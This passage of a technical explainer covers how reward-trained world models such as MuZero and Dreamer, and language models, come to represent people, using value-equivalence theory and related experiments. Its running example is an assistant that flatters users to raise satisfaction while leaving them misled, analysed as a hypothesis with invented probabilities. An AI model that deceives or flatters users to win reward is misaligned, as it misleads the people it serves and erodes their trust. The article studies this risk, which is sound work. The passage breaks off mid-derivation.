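# How reward-trained world models represent people: useful distortions, influence and detection

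## What is a world model, and how does reward shape it?

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that predicts what follows from the agent's actions. A chess program uses one to look ahead at the opponent's replies, and a warehouse robot uses one to judge whether a box will tip. Engineers can train such a model to predict what happens as fully as it can, or to predict only what matters for reward, the number that scores the agent's results. When the environment contains people, this choice affects what the agent believes about them. An assistant that earns reward by pleasing its users benefits from knowing what pleases them, but it may have no use for knowing whether they leave the conversation with true beliefs.

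That suggests the hypothesis that agents whose models learn from reward come to hold beliefs about people that are useful for influencing them, but false or missing on other matters. No experiment has yet tested the whole hypothesis, but the theory of model learning and work on game-playing agents, robots and language models provide evidence on parts of it.

People use the term "world model" loosely. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, count six kinds of object called world models, including video generators. Their broad definition covers anything that predicts or generates future states of the world, while their narrow one requires a model to predict what would happen if the agent took a given action. A discussion of influence needs the narrow definition, because influencing someone means acting in a way that changes them.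 Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses a broader definition that includes any learned representation of how an environment is built or how it changes. This covers world models that nobody built as a separate component, which is the usual case in language models.

### States, actions and rewards

For example, an assistant might answer one question from one user, either honestly or with flattery. The user ends up satisfied or not, and informed or misled, which makes four possible outcomes. The reward is 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 otherwise, whatever the user now believes. In the simplest version, the conversation ends after that answer.

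Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, has a standard vocabulary for such problems, which Murphy (2024) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*. A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment, here the user's question, mood and beliefs. An *action* $a$ is something the agent can do. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *transition model* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For the assistant, the true transition model is a list of eight probabilities, one for each of the four outcomes after each of the two answers. A world model in the narrow sense is the agent's learned estimate of $T$, usually together with an estimate of the reward.

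Everything outside the agent counts as its environment, including the user. In the formalism, a door opening when pushed and a person changing their mind when flattered are both transitions from $s$ to $s'$, and an agent can plan for either in the same way. But the agent can't see a person's beliefs as it can see a door's position. In Zhu's formulation the agent therefore receives *observations*, which may reveal only part of the underlying state, and has to infer the rest from the history of the interaction. The assistant has the user's typed words to go on, so if the user never writes anything that shows they were misled, the assistant has little evidence of it to learn from.

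Rewards often arrive late, so an agent needs a way to judge a state by what it leads to. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected sum of future rewards from state $s$ under a given policy, with later rewards counting less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 does the shrinking: at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. To compute values, the agent repeats the *Bellman update*:

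$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big]$$

$R(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The new estimate of a state's value is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the states they might lead to. Repeated across all states, the update converges to the policy's true value function. In the one-answer conversation there is no later reward, so an answer's value is the probability that it satisfies the user.

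In that formula, the transition model is used only to weight the values $V(s')$. Two models with the same rewards and weighted averages therefore give the same update, however much their predicted outcomes differ. The theory of value equivalence starts from this fact.

### Prediction loss and value loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures error. A prediction loss penalises a model for wrong predictions of what the agent observes. The usual version is maximum likelihood, which Wei, Lambert and colleagues (*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) write as maximising the average of $\log \hat{M}(s' \mid s,a)$ over recorded transitions, where $\hat{M}$ is the learned model. Suppose a flattering answer leaves a user satisfied and misled, and the record shows both. The penalty then depends on the probability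 the model gave to "satisfied and misled", and any probability it placed on "satisfied and informed" does not reduce the penalty.

A value loss penalises a model only for wrong predictions of reward or value, for instance by the squared difference between predicted and actual reward. For the same user, the target is 1, and the loss does not take into account whether the user was informed or misled.

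Training on prediction and training on reward differ less in practice than in theory. A prediction loss covers only what the agent observes, so if nothing the user types reveals the misunderstanding, training on prediction does no more than training on reward to make the model represent it. A value loss can also indirectly train the model to represent the user's beliefs. A misled user may come back angry a week later, and if training counts rewards that far ahead, the misunderstanding lowers the agent's expected return.

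### Why accuracy and reward come apart

Many designers of model-based agents have trained the model on prediction and trusted that better predictions would make for better decisions. A theorem stands behind the trust. Wei and colleagues give a version of the *simulation lemma*, which limits the gap between the total discounted reward that a policy earns inside the model and what it earns in the world. For rewards between 0 and 1, and a policy that has not changed since it gathered the training data, the gap is at most

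$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the model's predicted probabilities lie from the true ones. A perfect model has no gap. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is about 14,000, while no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the guarantee is empty until $\varepsilon$ falls below roughly 0.00005. In complex environments, as Wei and colleagues point out, the error may never reach zero even with unlimited data, because a model of limited size cannot represent the environment exactly.

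A world model has to leave something out, and the loss determines what. Murphy gives the example of an agent that works from images. Its model may devote its capacity to background pixels, because predicting them reliably lowers the average error, and neglect the small moving object the task depends on. People are presumably harder to model than pixels, and any model of a person will be incomplete.

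Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem and measured it in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running figure. They compared each model's accuracy with the reward a controller earned using it. On data from expert runs, more accurate models tended to earn more reward. On data that covered the full range of situations, there was no clear trend. They also altered only the last layer of one cartpole model, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that would lower the reward without hurting accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and accuracy improved slightly.

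That search was adversarial, so it shows that a model can predict well and still lead to bad decisions, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. The experiment also modeled a pole on a cart, which has no beliefs. It supports one premise of the hypothesis about people, that a model's average accuracy and its usefulness for reward are separate properties. Wei and colleagues note that, in theory, an ideal Bayesian agent that fully tracked its uncertainty about the model would lose nothing by learning from one-step prediction. Tracking that uncertainty is generally intractable, so real agents still face the mismatch.

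Objective mismatch persists in more realistic models. *World-in-World* (2025), a benchmark that tests generative world models inside acting agents, found that visual quality alone does not guarantee success at the task, and that controllability matters more. Yu and colleagues conclude from their survey that the builders of such models have run into objective mismatch again without adopting the older remedies. Those remedies are called *decision-aware model learning*, which covers any method that trains a world model for the decisions it supports and not for predictive accuracy alone. Researchers judge these methods mainly by the reward that agents earn with them, which does not penalize errors about things the reward doesn't depend on.

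### How reward reaches the model

The most cautious design keeps reward out of the world model. Engineers train the model on prediction, freeze it, and then use reward to train only a policy, on sequences the model generates. Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, comes close to this design. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a network to predict video from past frames and from mouse and keyboard actions. In the last stage, they kept the body of the network frozen and trained the policy by reinforcement learning on sequences the network generated. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it after learning from recorded data alone.

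The separation is imperfect. In a middle stage, Hafner and colleagues also trained the network to predict rewards and actions, while still training it on the video loss. They report that unfreezing the whole network in the last stage helps a little, but that the prediction losses must then stay on to preserve what the network has learned.

Reward can shape a world model through the data, even when its gradients are blocked. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 built-in drives, such as curiosity, that reward an agent for exploring. During exploration, they kept all reward gradients (the signals by which a loss adjusts a network's weights) from reaching the world model. Each drive still shaped the model because it led the agent to collect different experience. In cartpole, Lambert and colleagues found that when a model learned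 only from data gathered by a reward-seeking controller, its errors on the wider range of situations rose rapidly. An assistant that has learned to flatter would have a similar problem. It would seldom give honest answers and so would collect little data on how people respond to them, which would leave its model of those responses poorly supported even if reward never entered the model's loss.

In DreamerV3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, prediction and reward train the model together. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes a model that compresses what the agent senses into an internal representation. A decoder reconstructs the observation from that representation, and a reward predictor estimates the reward. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) gives the loss, whose reconstruction and reward terms adjust the same parameters. The reconstruction term discourages the model from dropping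 visible details, because dropping them makes the decoder's output worse. Keller and colleagues switched their agents to this joint training after exploration, when they let the gradients of a task reward flow through the model that exploration had built.

Some prediction terms do much less to tie a model to its observations. TD-MPC2, another agent that Murphy describes, has no decoder. Its model predicts reward, value and its own encoding of the next observation. Murphy notes that a self-prediction loss of this kind, used alone, has a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every observation to the same constant. So if the encoder discards the signs that a user was misled, the model can predict the next encoding perfectly without representing that the user was misled.

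### MuZero

An agent can also learn its model from reward, value and policy targets alone. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known example. MuZero matched the superhuman program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

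MuZero's network has three parts. The representation function $h$ turns past observations into a hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy, which is an initial estimate of which moves are promising. To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search. It applies $g$ repeatedly to try out sequences of actions, uses $f$ to evaluate where they lead, and favours the moves the search visited most.

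Training replays stretches of recorded play. The network starts from real observations, steps forward $K$ times (five, in the experiments) using the actions that the agent really took, and compares three predictions with three targets at each step:

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[L_{\text{reward}}(\hat{r}_k, r_k) + L_{\text{value}}(\hat{v}_k, z_k) + L_{\text{policy}}(\hat{p}_k, p_k)\Big] + c\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

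A hat marks a prediction, and $k$ counts the steps. The reward term compares the predicted reward $\hat{r}_k$ with the reward $r_k$ the agent received. The value term compares the predicted value $\hat{v}_k$ with a target $z_k$. In board games, $z_k$ is the final result; in Atari, it is the reward from the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rest. The policy term compares the predicted policy $\hat{p}_k$ with $p_k$, the move probabilities the search produced. The remaining term keeps the network's weights $w$ small.

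This training uses observations as input but never as a target. The hidden states are, in the words of Schrittwieser and colleagues, "free to represent state in whatever way is relevant" to predicting values and policies, and need not match the true state of the environment. The policy target adds no independent check, because it comes from a search that uses predicted rewards and values. In an assistant built this way, the hidden state after a flattering answer would have to be useful for predicting the user's satisfaction. It could also record that the user was misled, but the loss would not require it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how well MuZero's model meets even its own targets.

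### Language models

A chatbot usually has no separate world model component. Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, which produces a *base model*. They then train the same weights further on instructions, human preferences or reward to produce a *post-trained model*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude are current examples of post-trained models.

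Zhu explains how text prediction can produce something like a world model. A record of an interaction alternates between actions and observations, which in a chat are the assistant's replies and the user's messages. A network that predicts the assistant's next reply from the history has a policy, $\pi(a \mid h)$. If it also predicts what the user writes after that reply, it has a transition model over observations, $p(o' \mid h, a)$. One network can learn both from one objective, and which one it computes depends on whose turn comes next. Zhu cautions that a network that predicts plausible text may still be unreliable about the effects of unfamiliar actions. Some web-browsing agents, such as WebDreamer, use a separate simulator by design, but language models don't inherently have one.

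Reinforcement then adjusts the weights that hold both abilities. Dreamer 4's engineers could freeze the predictive part of their network or keep training it to predict. Developers who train a chatbot on user satisfaction need not do either. Text prediction penalises a network for confusing a misled speaker with an informed one, at least where the two would write different things. A reward for satisfaction does not include this penalty, so if training on it happened to blur the distinction without lowering satisfaction, the reward would do nothing to restore it.

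## What must a value-equivalent model get right about a person?

A reward for user satisfaction lets a model confuse misled users with informed ones, but it still penalises some mistakes about people. The theory of value equivalence identifies those mistakes, at least in the ideal case where the model's value estimates are exactly right.

### Value-aware model learning

The theory began with an objection from Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017). In *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, they called it "an overkill" to fit a full probabilistic model of an environment while ignoring the decision problem the model is for. They proposed *value-aware model learning*, which compares the expected value of the next state under the learned model $\hat T$ with its expected value under the true model $T$. Nobody knows the value function when training starts, so they used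 the worst-case difference over all the value functions the agent might use.

Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, replaced the worst case with the successive value functions that planning produces. The first is the reward, so initially the model only has to get the expected next reward right. Each later function includes consequences one step further ahead, and the model has to get that function's expected value right too.

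A good predictive model passes this test automatically. If no state is worth more than $V_{\max}$ in absolute terms, then

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'\mid s,a)-\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s')\Big| \le V_{\max}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the gap between true and predicted probabilities that maximum likelihood training reduces. The converse fails. Farahmand's extreme case is a value function that is the same in every state. The left-hand side is then zero for any model, however wrong. An agent that earned the same whatever its users did could believe anything about them at no cost.

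In less extreme cases too, a value-aware loss treats any two next states of equal value as interchangeable, as *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based* (2021) points out. But it can also be stricter than a loss that measures error in the predicted state. A post from a University of Toronto lab, *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, notes that where the value function changes steeply, a small error in the predicted state can cause a large error in value. A user who is about to notice flattery would be such a case, because the agent could lose the whole reward by slightly misjudging their mood.

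### One flattering answer

The example of the assistant that gives one answer to one user shows how inaccurate a model can be while its values are all correct. The table gives invented probabilities for the four outcomes, and its last column shows a false model of flattery.

| Outcome | Honest answer (true) | Flattering answer (true) | Flattering answer (false model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, informed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
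| Satisfied, misled | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dissatisfied, informed | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Dissatisfied, misled | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Total satisfied** | **0.6** | **0.9** | **0.9** |
| **Total informed** | **0.9** | **0.1** | **1.0** |

The reward is 1 for a satisfied user, so the true value of flattery is 0.9. The false model gives the same value, so its value loss is zero. But it predicts that a flattered user always ends up informed, when only one in ten does. Its prediction loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to the outcome that follows flattery 80% of the time.

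The example assumes that the agent computes its reward from the predicted outcome. If the agent instead learned the expected reward of each answer directly, as $R(s,a)$, a one-answer conversation would not constrain the predicted outcomes.

### Policies and test functions

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a general form. Take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a number to each state. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ if

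$$\mathcal{B}_\pi v = \hat{\mathcal{B}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_\pi v$ is the Bellman update of $v$ under policy $\pi$, computed with one model, and $\hat{\mathcal{B}}_\pi v$ is the same update computed with the other. This definition covers value-aware learning. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) note in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the models with zero loss in Farahmand's iterative version are exactly those that are value equivalent to the environment for the agent's current value estimate.

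The functions in $\mathcal{V}$ can be any numerical features of states, not only value functions. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) calls such features *test functions*, because each one can be used to check the model's predictions against a known average. "Satisfied" is a test function that equals 1 for the first two outcomes in the table and 0 for the others. "Informed" equals 1 for the first and third outcomes and 0 for the others.

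Each policy or function added to the sets adds equations that a model must satisfy, so some models drop out of the equivalent class and none can enter it. The true model always remains in the class because it satisfies every equation.

For the assistant, each answer has four outcome probabilities. They must sum to 1 and give the right expected satisfaction, which leaves two free dimensions for each answer. After flattery, the two satisfied outcomes must have a total probability of 0.9 and the two dissatisfied outcomes a total of 0.1, but the model can split each total in any way. Its predicted probability that the user is informed can therefore be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true after an honest answer, so a value-equivalent model can predict that honesty always misleads people and flattery always informs them.

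Adding "informed" as a second test function rules out the false model, which predicts an average of 1.0 after flattery when the true average is 0.1. The two tests still leave one free dimension for each answer. For example, a model that predicts (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0) after flattery passes both, although it implies that all dissatisfied users are informed, when in truth they are all misled. Adding a third test function, "satisfied and informed", leaves only the true probabilities.

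Grimm and colleagues give a general upper bound on the number of free dimensions, $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk)$, for $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions. With one policy for each action, that comes to $|\mathcal{S}| - k$ for each state and action. For four outcomes and one function the bound is three, but four probabilities that sum to 1 have only three free dimensions even with no test function. The bound is loose because the proof does not use that constraint. In a related result, Letcher and colleagues use it to show that when an action has $N$ known possible outcomes, $N-1$ reward functions are generally enough to identify the probabilities, or three for the assistant.

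### What counts as a new test

Adding a test function to $\mathcal{V}$ constrains a model further only if the function is not a weighted sum of functions already in the set. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that passes the tests in $\mathcal{V}$ also passes every test in its *span*, the set of all such weighted sums. For example, "dissatisfied" is 1 minus "satisfied", and every model gets the average of a constant right, so testing for dissatisfaction adds nothing. Similarly, adding star ratings and complaint counts to an assistant's reward would not constrain its model further if both were rescaled measures of satisfaction.

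Policies combine in a similar way, with weights that can differ from state to state. Suppose $\Pi$ contains only a policy that tosses a fair coin between honesty and flattery. The update averages their values, 0.6 and 0.9, to 0.75. A model that swaps the two values gives the same average and counts as value equivalent, although an agent that planned with it would choose the less rewarding answer. Adding the policy "always be honest" to $\Pi$ rules out this model. Two policies, one that is always honest and one that always flatters, cover every mixture, and in general one policy for each action is enough.

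A model that is value equivalent for both policies must predict that flattery raises the chance that the user is satisfied from 0.6 to 0.9. It has to represent the agent's influence on the user exactly, as far as that influence changes the reward.

If the policies span all policies and the functions span all functions, the class contains only the true model, or is empty if the network cannot represent that model. Limited networks often can't. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood may then miss an available value-equivalent model. Their proof uses a model with one adjustable number for each state, and the same construction works for the assistant. Suppose its model of honest answers can adjust only the probability of "satisfied and informed" and must split the rest equally among the other three outcomes. Maximum likelihood sets that probability to the true 0.5 and so predicts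 that 67% of users end up satisfied, when 60% do. A value-equivalent model sets it to 0.4 and correctly predicts 60%. But it also predicts that 60% of users end up informed, which is further from the true 90% than maximum likelihood's 67%.

A value-equivalent model does not always trade accuracy about satisfaction against accuracy about information. If the model of flattery could adjust only "satisfied and misled", the value-equivalent setting would be more accurate about both.

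Grimm and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training in a four-room maze, a simple catching game and cartpole, varying the models' capacity and the choice of functions. Agents with models trained for value equivalence generally earned more reward, especially when the models were small. Those results do not measure what else the models got wrong.

### Proper value equivalence

A model that had to pass every test would save no capacity, so designers want to stop well short of the collapse. In a second paper, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, looked for the loosest requirement that still guarantees good plans. They considered models that agree with the environment after many Bellman updates and not just one. Repeated updates turn any starting function into the policy's own value function, so in the limit the requirement becomes

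$$\hat v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

A model that meets it is *proper value equivalent*. Designers no longer have to choose any functions, because each policy brings its own.

Unlike the original class, this one usually contains many models even when $\Pi$ includes every policy. In the one-answer conversation, for example, policies differ in how often they flatter, but the four final outcomes have the same values (1, 1, 0 and 0) under every policy. Adding policies therefore never adds "informed" as a test, so the false model of flattery, paired with a correct model of honesty, stays in the class.

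Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives the right value for every policy, a planner that finds the best policy in the model has also found the best policy in the environment. The model only needs the right values for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. If a designer leaves out even one of these, the guarantee can fail, because the missing policy might be the only optimal one.

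### Omission and substitution

A proper value-equivalent model can be wrong about a person in two ways. In an *omission*, the model leaves out a fact about the person. For example, an assistant's model might have only two outcomes, "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", and give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after flattery. It would not represent whether the user was informed. In a *substitution*, the model predicts a false outcome that has the same value as the true one. The false model does this when it predicts "satisfied and informed" instead of "satisfied and misled".

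A theorem by Grimm and colleagues shows what a model can leave out. If the value of every policy under consideration depends only on one part of the state, $x$, the model can assign any dynamics to the other part, $y$, without affecting planning. Their example of $y$ is the background of an image. If reward depends only on satisfaction, the theorem applies to a user's false beliefs just as it does to the background.

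They also observed substitution in a trained model. In a maze called Four Rooms, they drew one model at random from the proper value-equivalent class and followed the optimal policy through it. The simulated agent often moved diagonally, which the maze does not allow. They wrote that the errors had to "balance out" because the model still gave every policy its correct value. Training for value equivalence can therefore produce models with false dynamics. The maze contained no people, so this result does not show how often such errors concern human beliefs.

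Current methods use this freedom deliberately. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for planning towards goals from recorded data, requires only that a predicted state lie on the correct *level set* of the value function, the set of all states with the same value. This looser requirement is meant to make more models usable. For an assistant rewarded for satisfaction, satisfied users lie on the same level set whether they are informed or misled.

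The difference between omission and substitution matters when the reward changes. Suppose engineers start rewarding the assistant only when the user is both satisfied and informed. The true expected reward is now 0.5 for honesty and 0.1 for flattery. An agent with the false model predicts 0.9 for flattery, so it continues to flatter. An agent whose model has only two outcomes cannot compute the new reward, and its engineers would notice that failure sooner.

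### When the misunderstanding costs reward

If misled users later come back angry, their misunderstanding lowers the agent's return, but this constrains the model less than one might expect. Suppose each satisfied but misled user lowers the return by half a point. Ignoring discounting, the four outcomes are now worth 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Honesty is worth 0.55 and flattery 0.5, so the agent should be honest. The false model in the table still gives flattery a value of 0.9, so it is no longer value equivalent.

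A model that predicts (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) after flattery is value-equivalent. It gets the total of 0.5 right, so the agent makes the right choice, even though the model predicts an informed user every time. In this model, flattery earns less because it often leaves people dissatisfied, while in reality it earns less because it misleads them.

Scoring the immediate reward separately from what follows removes most of this freedom. The model must then predict a 0.9 probability of satisfaction and an average later loss of 0.4 points. It can do both only by assigning a probability of 0.1 to a satisfied, informed user and 0.8 to a satisfied, misled one. The model can still divide the dissatisfied users between informed and misled in any proportion, so its predicted probability of an informed user lies between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the true 0.1. A detailed reward signal can therefore teach a model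 a good deal about people's beliefs, provided that those beliefs affect reward and that training counts the effect.

MuZero's loss has separate terms for reward and value at each step, so it can supply this kind of detail. Grimm and colleagues show in their 2021 paper that it also limits the error that proper value equivalence forbids. If $\pi$ is the policy that gathered the training data, then

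$$\lVert v_\pi - \hat{\mathcal{B}}_\pi^{K} v_\pi \rVert^2 \le C \cdot \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{MuZero}}]$$

The left-hand side measures how far the policy's true value function moves under $K$ Bellman updates in the model. It is zero when the model is proper value equivalent for $\pi$, and $C$ is a constant. The derivation simplifies MuZero by using squared errors and by treating the search's value estimate as the network's own. It also assumes that value errors are not concentrated in states the agent rarely visits.

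The guarantee covers only one policy, so if the assistant always flatters, the guarantee does not extend to honest answers. Grimm and colleagues tried to cover more policies by storing past ones and training on their value functions too, which slightly improved the median score across 57 Atari games.

Human variability weakens the guarantee further. If 90% of flattered users are satisfied, a model that predicts 0.9 still has an average squared error of 0.09, because each user is either satisfied or not. The loss never reaches zero, so the inequality can't prove that the model's values are exactly right.

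### Training on many goals

Each new reward function can act as a new test function, so agents that learn many goals have less room for error. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment with random outcomes, an agent's exact action values (the expected sum of rewards after taking each action) determine the true transition model for almost all choices of reward functions, if there are at least as many goals as states. Varying the policy or the discount factor does not generally make up for having too few goals. For any number of states four or greater, they construct environments in which no single reward function identifies the model, even given the action values for every policy and every discount factor.

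Their construction moves probability between final outcomes without changing the total probability or the expected reward. The false model of flattery does the same by moving 0.8 from "satisfied, misled" to "satisfied, informed", and 0.1 from "dissatisfied, misled" to "dissatisfied, informed".

Deterministic environments leave a value-equivalent model much less room for error. If each action has one certain outcome and no two outcomes have the same value, the value alone identifies the outcome, and Letcher and colleagues show that one reward function is almost always enough for this. Random outcomes and ties in value make substitution possible. People's responses are uncertain, and a reward that records only satisfaction creates many ties.

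Letcher and colleagues also found that agents can learn far more than the paper's theorems guarantee. They trained agents to move a simulated two-joint arm, called Reacher, towards four target positions, and searched for the transition model most consistent with each agent's action values. The recovered models were highly accurate, with a normalised squared error of about 0.0001, even though the action values were only roughly right. Policies trained entirely inside those models were close to optimal at reaching target velocities, although none of the training goals involved velocity.

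This is evidence against assuming that reward-trained agents learn only about the variables in their rewards. However, the physics of an arm ties position to velocity, so an agent can hardly predict where the arm will be without information about its velocity. A user's satisfaction need not depend so closely on whether their beliefs are true. The experiment also used several goals and a deterministic environment, which both favour accurate recovery.

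A value-equivalent model must therefore be accurate about how actions change expected reward through the person. It may be wrong about other things, but it need not be. An assistant that correctly predicted which users it would mislead would satisfy the same equations as one that believed it misled nobody. The equations allow the false beliefs described in the hypothesis about reward-trained agents, but whether an agent acquires them depends on its loss, data and network.

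## Which errors about people does reward-based training favour?

Some training losses favour particular false beliefs about people. One favours models in which people's responses vary less than they really do (*reduced spread*), and another favours models in which people give high-reward responses more often than they really do (*optimistic bias*). The experiments behind both results used random test problems, mazes and simulated robots, so applying the results to people is an inference from the mathematics.

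### How sampling penalises variety

A value-aware loss is meant to compare average values in the model and the environment, but each recorded interaction shows only one response. In practice, training often draws one outcome $\hat x$ from the model, takes one outcome $x$ from the record, and squares the difference between their values. Voelcker and colleagues show that this shortcut changes which model the loss prefers. On average,

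$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat x)-V(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat x)]-\mathbb{E}[V(x)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[V(\hat x)] + \mathrm{Var}[V(x)]$$

This follows from adding and subtracting both averages inside the square. The cross terms vanish because the two draws are independent. The first term on the right is the intended loss, and the last depends only on the environment. The middle term penalises the model for predicting any variation in values.

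Suppose a person's response to a request is worth 0 or 10 to the agent, with equal chance. The average is 5 and the variance is 25. If the loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual value, a model that samples responses with the true probabilities has an expected loss of 50, because its own variance of 25 adds to the person's. A model that always predicts a response worth 5 is off by 5 every time, so its loss is 25. Both models have the right average value, but training favours the one that always predicts a lukewarm response, which the person never gives.

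If no response is worth 5, the shortcut can distort the average too. Take the assistant that earns 1 for a satisfied user and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the true probability of satisfaction and $q$ the model's. The expected loss is the chance that the two draws disagree:

$$q(1-p)+p(1-q) = p+q(1-2p)$$

Whenever $p$ is above one half, this falls as $q$ rises, so the best model predicts that everyone is satisfied. It would predict 100% satisfaction after both honesty (truly 60%) and flattery (truly 90%), and the agent would lose the information that flattery satisfies people more often. Reduced spread can therefore make a model less useful for influencing people, the opposite of what the hypothesis about reward-trained agents predicts.

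The variance term also acts only on differences in value, so it does not favour "satisfied and informed" over "satisfied and misled", or the reverse.

### Correcting the loss

Averaging the values of $k$ samples from the model shrinks the penalty to $1/k$ of its size. With at least two samples, training can also estimate the penalty and subtract it. Voelcker and colleagues propose this correction, which they call *calibrated value-aware model learning*. The extra samples come from the model, so they require no new interactions with the environment.

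With four samples, the true model in the 0-or-10 example has a loss of 31.25 before the correction and 25 after it. The model that always predicts 5 has a loss of 25 either way. So the correction removes the incentive to drop people's variety, but it gives no incentive to keep it, because the two models are now tied.

MuZero's loss trains the value function as well as the model, which causes a separate error. Suppose the model predicts that a person accepts a request, which is worth 10, when the person actually refused, which is worth 0. The loss then pulls the estimated value of acceptance towards 0. In the reverse case, it pulls the value of refusal towards 10. This happens even if the model's probabilities are perfect, and if the value function learned from nothing else, both responses would end up with a value of 5. Correcting for variance can make the average value right, but it does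 not guarantee that the value of each response is right. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss only for the model, and training the value function by an ordinary method that compares each state's value with the reward that followed that same state.

They tested the losses on 1,000 small random problems, each with 50 states and ten possible successors per state, using models of limited capacity. In nearly deterministic problems, the correction made no difference to models trained on value alone. When outcomes were random, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest error in predicted value, lower than maximum likelihood. The MuZero-style loss did poorly even in deterministic problems, because the models started out with highly random predictions. The correction also clearly raised the reward of MuZero-style agents controlling a simulated humanoid, though it mattered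 less for a simulated dog. These tests show that the variance term matters in training, but they did not measure how much variety the models lost.

### One prediction for a varied population

MuZero and most of its relatives avoid the variance term because their models are deterministic. They predict a single next hidden state, so the predicted value cannot vary. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can still get values right when outcomes are random. If the possible states form a connected, bounded range and value changes continuously across it, then some state has exactly the average value, and the model can predict that state. The proof also assumes that the environment's probabilities change continuously and that the encoder keeps distinct states distinct. The proof covers only predictions one step ahead, and it shows that a suitable model exists but doesn't show that training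 will find it.

An agent could therefore choose well using a deterministic model that predicts a hidden state worth 5 for the 0-or-10 person, even though the model represents no disagreement among people. In this case the architecture removes the spread, and the loss does not penalise the omission. If engineers later wanted the agent to avoid requests that some people strongly resent, it could not use this model to distinguish them from requests to which everybody is indifferent.

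Agents such as TD-MPC2 add a self-prediction loss, which can conflict with the value loss. When outcomes are random, the best single prediction of the next encoding is its average. If the encoder represents a delighted user as 1 and a furious user as −1, and each is equally likely, the average is 0, which might represent an indifferent user. If delighted users have a value of 10, indifferent users 1 and furious users 0, the average encoding has a value of 1, but the true average value is 5. The two losses agree in general only if value is a linear function of the encoding plus a constant.

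A model that can represent several futures may still predict only one. In *Valdi*, Lindenberg and Chitta (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates predictions by removing noise, together with reward and value losses on a car-racing game. The track ahead was hidden, so several continuations were possible, but the model usually predicted only one. More denoising steps produced more varied predictions and slightly worse driving. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the value loss, and using a single denoising step may explain the narrow predictions just as well.

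### Why the best model can be optimistic

Optimistic bias comes from a different attempt to fix objective mismatch. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on one shared objective. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions. Let $p(\tau)$ be its probability in the real environment, $q(\tau)$ its probability in the model, and $R(\tau)$ its total discounted reward, which must be positive. The agent wants a high expected return in the real environment but practises on trajectories from the model, so the derivation rewrites one in terms of the other:

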